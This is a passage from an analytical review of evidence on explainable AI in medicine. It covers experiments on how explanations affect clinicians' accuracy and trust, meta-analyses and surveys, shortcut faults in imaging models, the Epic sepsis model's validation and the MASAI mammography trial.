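|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, public | 623 lay people | Melanoma or mole | 17% | In one of two orders | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 153 primary care physicians | Name the skin disease | About 21% | In one of two orders | Yes |
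| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Name the disease from a scan and description | 20% to 35% | No | Partly, since short answers could include reasons |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | Multiple-choice questions | About 13% | Yes | No |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 clinicians, mostly in internal medicine | Diagnosis and next steps in written cases | Not reported as a rate | In one of two groups | No |
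| Trial in Pakistan | 44 physicians trained in AI | Diagnosis of written cases | Errors added to half the cases in one group | Optional | No |

Some of the conflict disappears once we separate the effect of AI advice from the effect of its explanation. The gains of 11.8 points with CORA and 12.2 points with step-by-step reasoning are both relative to having no AI. Compared with no AI, physicians in Xu and colleagues' study gained 17.7 points even with the least helpful written explanations.

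The results differ mainly in the effect of the explanation, which was 7.2 points for the radiologists with step-by-step reasoning and −8.1 points for the primary care physicians with GPT-4V's text. The confidence intervals overlap only between 0.3 and 4.4 points, so a small benefit in both experiments is possible. But the explanations also differed. The radiologists read reasoning that GPT-4 had produced along with its diagnosis, and asking for that reasoning made the diagnosis slightly more accurate. The primary care physicians read a justification of another program's diagnosis, which GPT-4V's text could not change. Neither kind of text necessarily describes how the AI reached its answer.

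Task difficulty can also hide an effect. The primary care physicians had almost no accuracy to lose when the AI was wrong. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), accuracy was instead too high to improve much. The study's 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with explanations presented as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. They were right 97.5% of the time with a reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did affect trust, which was highest for highlighted text. A manufacturer who chose a format by its trust ratings would have had no evidence that it improved diagnosis.

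Expertise probably explains some of the remaining difference. A primary care physician can compare a claim about an irregular border with what she knows about skin disease, while a patient may accept it. But the physicians in Pakistan and the dermatology physicians were also experts, and wrong advice still misled many of them. The experiments are consistent with experience giving partial protection that may fail when a case is hard or the evidence looks convincing.

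### Newer language models

All the language models in these experiments are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact effects are unlikely to carry over. A newer model may give better advice, cite more relevant passages or express doubt more clearly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident. The benefit of searching for sources may also shrink, because in Chanda and colleagues' test on recent case reports it raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 10.9 for Llama-4.

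Newer models, however, aren't necessarily accurate at every task. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) showed 200 biopsied skin lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each chose the right diagnosis from six options for about 42% of them. An older image network that Lynch had adapted with dermatology images was right for 62%. Both language models mistook one melanoma on an ear for a harmless growth and said the patient could be discharged. Doctors had considered every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy, so the set was harder than an ordinary clinic's. Still, a patient who photographs a mole today could receive a well-written explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

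Readers tend to follow fluent explanations, and because this tendency is theirs, it is more likely to persist than any model's error rate. Better models would make the resulting harm rarer but also harder to measure. Xu and colleagues collected 7,476 judgements, of which 1,246 were lay judgements of wrong outputs. If the AI had been wrong in only 5% of cases, they would have needed almost 25,000 judgements to collect as many lay judgements of wrong outputs.

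## What reviews and surveys find

Most experiments with clinicians are too small to detect anything but a large effect. Reviews can combine many of them, but this doesn't fix an unsuitable comparison. Studies that compare explained AI advice with no AI at all can't show what the explanation added, even when combined.

### Counting favourable results

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading AI. The reviewers searched for studies up to November 2025 and classified the results by direction.

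| What the studies measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies, but not all of these results show that explanations help, because the reviewers accepted either AI without an explanation or no AI as the baseline. One study they list as positive is the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, in which nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's advice rather than the explanation.

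A rough calculation shows how much this could inflate the count. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 87 that compared people working with and without AI, 76 had results that favoured AI. Suppose that 20 of the 34 imaging studies made the same comparison, and that none of the explanations had any effect. At the rate in that review, about 17 of the 20 would still be positive because of the AI. If 6 of the other 14 favoured the explanation by chance, 23 of the 34 would be positive.

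Some of the 34 studies may not have measured decisions. The reviewers also sorted the 51 studies by design, and 21 were expert inspections or opinion surveys that didn't measure how clinicians diagnosed patients. That leaves only 30 that could have measured decisions, so the two classifications can't both be right. The reviewers accepted agreement with the AI as a measure of decisions, but agreement also rises when clinicians follow wrong advice.

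The median study had ten clinicians, and the largest had 118 participants, whom the reviewers describe as non-experts. The reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias and 31 at high risk, meaning that flaws in the design could have distorted the results.

Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, and two found that they did. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar cases. The reviewers conclude that examples work better than heat maps because they make clinicians compare alternatives. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly these two small studies and the one with 118 non-experts.

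### The average effect of an explanation

A meta-analysis is more informative than a count because it averages the sizes of the effects and gives more weight to precise studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from many fields and kept the two baselines apart. All the studies measured the share of decisions that people got right. To put different tasks on one scale, Haag divided each difference by the spread of individual scores:

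effect = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation

| Explained AI advice compared with | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| The same kind of advice, unexplained | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, AI advice with an explanation raises accuracy by about 5 points compared with no AI, but by only about 0.9 points compared with AI advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice rather than the explanation, although the advice's share can only be estimated roughly because the two comparisons draw on partly different studies.

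The figure of 0.09 may also be too high. The effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Common faults included unclear randomisation and dropping participants after assigning them to a group.

The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions (which include heat maps), 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These results don't support the imaging reviewers' preference for examples, but the interval for examples, −0.14 to 0.27, is too wide to refute it. Haag suspects that the effect depends on how well an explanation suits the task.

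Only two of the 27 reports concern medicine. One is on insulin doses and the other contains two studies of neurological diagnosis, and only one of these three studies is described as having a medical population. In the other reports, participants judged, for example, whether mushrooms were edible, whether hotel reviews were fake and whether defendants would reoffend. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice can affect the results. That rule would exclude the melanoma, neurosurgery and fetal-age experiments. The pooled effect is a reasonable first guess for medicine, but clinicians may respond differently.

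An average effect near zero can also hide harm, because an explanation may help when the AI is right but mislead when it is wrong.

### Trust and other measures

The evidence on trust is less consistent than the imaging count suggests. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies with practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation, and complex or contradictory explanations could reduce trust. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. One had only two physicians, and another didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part.

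Explanations can increase clinicians' trust without improving their judgement. In one study reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify wrong recommendations. An earlier study by the same team found that clinicians sometimes skipped explanations, or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

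Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 evaluations, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians each. Explanations generally raised trust and confidence in diagnoses but often increased mental effort. Strong and colleagues found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust asked people to rate their own trust, but a high rating can't show whether the trust was deserved.

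Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 suitable user studies but no consensus on how to evaluate explanations. Of the 274 health care papers that reached the last stage of selection, they rejected 84 for having no user study and another 39 for not evaluating the explanation.

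They also rejected 19 papers that used a simulated AI. Excluding such studies keeps a review realistic, since people can draw neater explanations than software produces. But simulation lets researchers decide when the advice will be wrong, so excluding it can also remove some of the best evidence on safety. The imaging review left out an experiment with 92 radiologists because people had designed the explanations. Heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions in that experiment, which covered 2,760 decisions.

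### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians usually say they want explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI is reliable and accurate. About 60 people answered, judging by the margins of error. The study takes the gap between these figures as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but the questions were separate, and people who doubt AI's accuracy may want better evidence of it rather than explanations.

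*Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 survey in Romania, reports that 87.8% of respondents would not trust a recommendation if they couldn't verify the reasoning behind it. Agreeing with such a statement is easy when it involves no trade-off, so the result doesn't show how many correct diagnoses respondents would give up for an explanation.

Physicians can want to understand AI better without wanting an explanation of each output. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* surveyed 941 American academic physicians. Of the 795 who answered a question about adoption, 144 were not adopting AI, and 58.3% of those 144 cited their own insufficient understanding of AI, while 56.3% cited distrust of its accuracy. Training might help with the lack of understanding, and published test results with the distrust, even without a heat map for each patient's result.

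Interviews show more clearly when clinicians would use an explanation. The 14 Australian critical-care experts in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations. Their trust also depended on the system's accuracy and on how well it fitted their work. Clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, wanted to know why the software had flagged a patient as high risk, but some wanted explanations more than others. They mostly looked for one when a prediction differed from their own judgement, which fits the argument that explanations are most useful in disagreements.

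In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), psychologists at a Danish online clinic tried out a model that suggests treatments based on patients' questionnaires. They liked seeing how uncertain the model was and which answers counted for and against each suggestion. But they would rely on it only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and they wanted ongoing performance data as well as explanations.

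### Explanation or accuracy

Reviews contain little about patients. Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar (2025), in *Evaluating explanation performance for clinical decision support systems for non-imaging data*, call patient involvement underexplored. Most of what we know about patients' views comes from surveys of their general attitudes.

The largest survey is *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). Of its 12,652 patients, 62.0% were positive about hospitals and clinics using AI to assist in diagnosis. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that the survey covered 43 countries and that patients markedly preferred explainable AI supervised by a physician. But patients who want an explanation may still care more about a correct diagnosis.

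*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes two studies that asked people to weigh explanation against accuracy, with apparently opposite results. One was a conjoint survey in dermatology, in which patients compared imaginary systems and researchers calculated how much each feature influenced their choices. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of the influence and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5% against 16.0%. The other study used citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before deciding. When participants had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% chose accuracy for health care, though participants preferred explanations for criminal justice.

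Much of this conflict could come from how the questions were asked. In a conjoint survey, a feature's apparent importance depends on how widely it varies. Accuracy will seem much more important if the imaginary systems are right 70% or 95% of the time than if they are right 90% or 92% of the time. The juries faced the trade-off directly and had time to think about it, so their answer is more relevant to a hospital facing the same trade-off. But jurors are not necessarily patients, and someone waiting for a cancer diagnosis might choose differently. In the dermatology survey, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions.

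Clinicians tend to think that patients care more about accuracy than about explanations. Those interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of computer-read heart tracings, generally agreed that patients want accurate systems and a clinician who takes responsibility. One said that explaining results to patients usually makes them more anxious.

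Online discussions show what people bring up when no researcher has prompted them. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, analysed 6,514 Reddit posts about such concerns. Human oversight was the topic of 31.6% of the posts and safety of about 30%, but only 8.6% were about explainability. The forums mix patients with health workers, and Reddit users aren't typical of either group. Still, many people who say they want explanations when surveyed may have more pressing worries.

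### Preferences and behaviour

Researchers sometimes treat clinicians' favourable opinions of an AI as evidence of better care. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* states that explanations have been shown to enhance clinical performance and decision quality. Its example is a sepsis study in which clinicians rated the AI as more useful, and felt more confident, when it explained its recommendations. These ratings don't show whether the clinicians chose better treatments.

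When researchers measure both opinions and behaviour, the two often differ. The imaging review describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood an AI's explanations. It also cites an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, which is when they would most need them. In the neurology studies that Haag includes, people who found the AI more explainable seemed to make worse decisions. By contrast, the clinicians in the fetal-age experiment who found explanations helpful did tend to improve, but there were only ten of them.

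*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) warns of a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of incorrect advice creates unwarranted trust. A manufacturer that chooses the explanation clinicians rate highest may be choosing the most persuasive one.

Interviews with clinicians could help researchers design better experiments. Most experiments show an explanation with every output, but many clinicians say they want one mainly for difficult cases or when they disagree with the AI. Researchers could also test explanations that appear only on request.

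## Cases and systems in use: how faults came to light and what was never tested

People who want medical models to be explainable often point to models that did well in tests for reasons that could have endangered patients. Such a case supports demanding explanations only if an explanation exposed the fault, or could have exposed it sooner than ordinary testing.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

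In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

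The project nevertheless rejected the neural networks, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. A less accurate model, trained on the same patients, produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent home patients with asthma, who most needed hospital care.

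Nobody found the asthma pattern inside the neural networks. The researchers assumed the networks had learned it too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They worried more about similar patterns they couldn't see. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

Exposing this fault took both an interpretable model and doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma. External validation would probably have missed it, because if other hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care, the predictions would have been accurate there too. They would have failed only once doctors used them to decide who got that care.

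Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 of the project's patients using an additive model that also had graphs for ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846), a hard-to-interpret combination of many decision trees. One of the graphs showed the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

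An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The redrawn graph would be partly a guess, because the data can't show how asthma patients fare without the usual care. Deleting the graph may leave some of the pattern in other inputs that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

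### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

There is evidence that a hospital marker could mislead a pneumonia detector. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

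The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have had an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each institution separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

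The researchers confirmed the cause by training new networks on selected X-rays. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the institutions.

| Pneumonia rate in training X-rays (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC on new X-rays from the same institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

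Networks that did better in the internal test did worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but reversing the imbalance so that most cases came from the NIH had a similar effect.

External validation and some simple comparisons exposed this shortcut, and a heat map helped to identify what the network might be using. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which institution an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

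Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

### COVID-19 detectors trained on two collections

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to see what the networks learned. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 others came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis.

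When the researchers tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted left and right markers, arrows that authors had added for publication, or the edges of the image. When an image generator altered a healthy patient's X-ray to resemble an infected one, it clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently changed the markers and the borders.

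DeGrave and colleagues tested these clues by swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The predictions moved in the expected direction, and by more than when random patches of the same size were swapped. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, probably because technicians had positioned patients differently in the two collections.

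The researchers conclude that explainable AI should be required before clinical use, because external validation can miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. For example, if men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 at every hospital in a study, a network could gain accuracy at all of them by recognising a patient's sex. The experiments showed that networks can recognise sex on X-rays from both collections, but they did not show that the COVID-19 detectors relied on it.

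The study supports the use of explanations by developers but not by doctors treating patients, because no doctor in it used the heat maps to make a decision. The heat maps also needed the swapping experiments to back them up. Anyone who knew that the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections could have predicted problems without an explanation, which is why the researchers also ask for better records of where images come from.

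### Ink, colour and skin texture

Surgeons often mark the skin around a lesion before removing it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a study in which a network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were markings beside them, and so correctly cleared significantly fewer of them. A likely reason is that doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so ink and melanoma often appear together in the training images.

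As with hospital markers, developers can test directly for reliance on ink once someone thinks of it. Even a known shortcut can remain in the data. The same paper kept photographs with surgical markings in its own collection, on the grounds that every lesion in it needed removal anyway. It acknowledges a theoretical risk that the outlined lesions are the more suspicious ones.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five skin classifiers, including two smartphone apps, for faults that nobody had named in advance. For each photograph, an image generator produced one altered version that the classifier rated benign and another that it rated malignant. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which was which, examined thousands of these images and recorded the differences.

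All five classifiers responded most often to how dark the lesion was, and nearly always in the direction a dermatologist would expect. But they also responded to hair, brown spots or texture on the surrounding skin, and to how pink the skin looked. The researchers tested the effect of pinkness by tinting 20,260 photographs. A pinker tint made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to label a lesion benign and another, Scanoma, more likely to label it malignant, so a phone's colour settings could affect a diagnosis.

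A heat map would probably not have revealed this, because a tint covers the whole photograph. The altered images were more useful, but they couldn't separate causes that look alike. Darker surrounding skin often pushed the classifiers towards a malignant result, and the researchers can't tell whether the cause was skin tone or poor lighting.

Ordinary testing had already shown that none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on an outside set of photographs with varied skin tones and rare diseases. The audit added a list of possible reasons for this, which a developer could use to collect better training images. Its results also suggest that a model whose reasons look sensible is not necessarily the most accurate. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which of two altered images looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate.

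### What exposed the faults, and how common they are

| Model | Fault | What exposed it | What explanations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk | Treats asthma as protective | A readable model and the doctors' knowledge | The readable rule was itself the evidence |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | Recognises the hospital | Tests at another institution | A heat map pointed to one of many clues |
| COVID-19 on X-rays | Responds to markers and positioning | Tests on another collection | Suspects for further experiments |
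| Melanoma or mole | Responds to ink | Results for moles with markings | Not needed once someone suspected ink |
| Five skin classifiers | Respond to tint, hair and skin texture | Altered images and dermatologists | Faults that nobody had named in advance |

Published cases like these prove that a model can score well while relying on the wrong things, and that people can detect this. They can't show how common such faults are, because researchers tend to study models they already suspect. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, describe the COVID-19 data as close to the worst possible case. A search that finds nothing is also less likely to become a well-known paper, and a fault that every method misses is never reported. For the same reasons, the table can't show how often explanations succeed.

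To estimate a rate, auditors would have to examine a random sample of the devices in clinical use, all in the same way, and they would need the developers' help. The skin audit required full access to each model, and the makers of several other well-known classifiers refused to provide it, so the choice of the five models audited depended partly on which developers were willing to share.

### The Epic sepsis model

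External validation revealed the best-documented fault in a widely used system. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can interpret if they have the weights, but Epic's formula was proprietary.

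*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised an alert for 6,971 patients. Only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

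Part of the problem was how Epic had defined the target. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company identified sepsis from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun to treat the infection.

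In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered across 77,582 stays at the same hospital by progressively removing the predictions that came too late to be useful.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
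| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Once the researchers excluded everything after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, the model did no better than guessing. Some of the drop may be because early predictions rest on fewer test results. Either way, an alarm that works mainly after the doctor has acted is of little use.

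An explanation that listed "antibiotics ordered" among the main reasons for an alert might have helped, because it could have shown a doctor that the alert reflected her own suspicion of sepsis. She would still not have known about the patients the model missed, because they produced no alert to explain. Disclosing the model's inputs and its definition of onset would have helped more, because a sepsis specialist who read them could have spotted the problem before any hospital used the model.

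Performance also varied widely between hospitals. The meta-analysis gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic disputed the criticism. Healthcare IT News reported on a more favourable study in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. That study, from the Cleveland hospital system MetroHealth, found that the warnings alerted staff before symptoms became visible. Both findings can be true, because a mediocre alarm may still speed up treatment if staff respond to it well.

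Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees whose outputs are added together, so it is harder to read than the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. It remained fairly accurate when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis (0.80 to 0.90). Although the less readable model did better, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of its method and each site had adjusted the new version to its own patients.

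The 2026 study also measured the effect of a less obvious weakness in the new model, which is unreliable during a patient's first hour if there is no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Epic had seen this in its own tests and advised users to disregard those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site, with the highest share at Michigan. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of the remaining cases, the model would give a usable warning for only about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis patients. Staff may already be examining many of the others in the emergency department, but a hospital that looked only at the AUC would not know about them.

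False alarms remain common. At the same threshold, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop it within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the alerts were live. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis.

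By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the 2021 findings were published. Publishing evidence of a fault evidently doesn't ensure that hospitals act on it, and there is no obvious reason to expect an on-screen explanation to be more effective.

### Mammography screening

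AI-supported breast screening has much stronger evidence behind it. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations that the software, Transpara, scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it scored as high risk. The radiologists also had the software's output to help them.

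Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, gives the later results.

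| Outcome | With AI support, compared with standard reading |
|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 against 5.0 (29% more) |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 6.7 percentage points higher |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% in both groups |
| Interval cancers | 12% lower, which could be due to chance |

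Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, are an important check on automation bias. If radiologists overlook cancers because the AI missed them, many of those cancers will appear later as interval cancers. MASAI was designed to test whether AI support meaningfully increased the number of interval cancers, and the number fell slightly. Some radiologists may still have followed wrong advice, but any harm from this evidently didn't outweigh the benefits.

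The MASAI trial supports the view that a well-tested black box can improve care without a detailed account of its reasoning. Choosing between one reader and two doesn't require an explanation. But the radiologists may have had some help understanding the output. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, shows how such software can outline a suspicious area and score the level of suspicion. Like a heat map, an outline is a limited form of explanation. MASAI compared AI-supported reading as a whole with standard reading, so it can't show whether outlines contributed to the result.

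In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their initial readings and they didn't need an explanation to make them. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it.

The evidence also applies to a particular version of a product. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared it with version 2.1 on stored examinations. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). A hospital that installs the update, which looks like an improvement, is still relying on a trial of the older version. It would have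 to check that the new version doesn't send many more healthy women's mammograms to a second reader, which would reduce the saving in work.

In autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease, software reads a photograph of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient, so no doctor is there to use a heat map to catch a mistake. Safety depends on testing and on what happens after a referral. Zech and colleagues cite a large study of networks that detect eye disease, in which the AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospitals, and agreement with human experts ranged from 65.8% to 91.2%. A clinic would need to know where in those ranges the software would fall with its own patients and cameras.

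### What the evidence on systems in use leaves out

Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one of their four sites and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. A local test would reveal this using only the model's past scores and the patients' records, whereas explanations of individual alerts would not.

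Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee better health either. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the new sepsis model reduces deaths, and they call for research on this. Because the model raises so many false alarms, some patients may get antibiotics they don't need while others benefit from earlier treatment, and a trial would have to count both.

Hospitals may also fail to learn from one another's mistakes. Discussing the Epic model in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Pew Charitable Trusts pointed out that nobody had to report to a central body when faulty AI of this kind led to poor care. Without such reports, researchers can't count the errors or compare error counts between systems with and without explanations. For consumer products, even basic facts may be missing. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues found no published account of how the two skin apps had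 been trained, and could only guess which photographs the makers had used.

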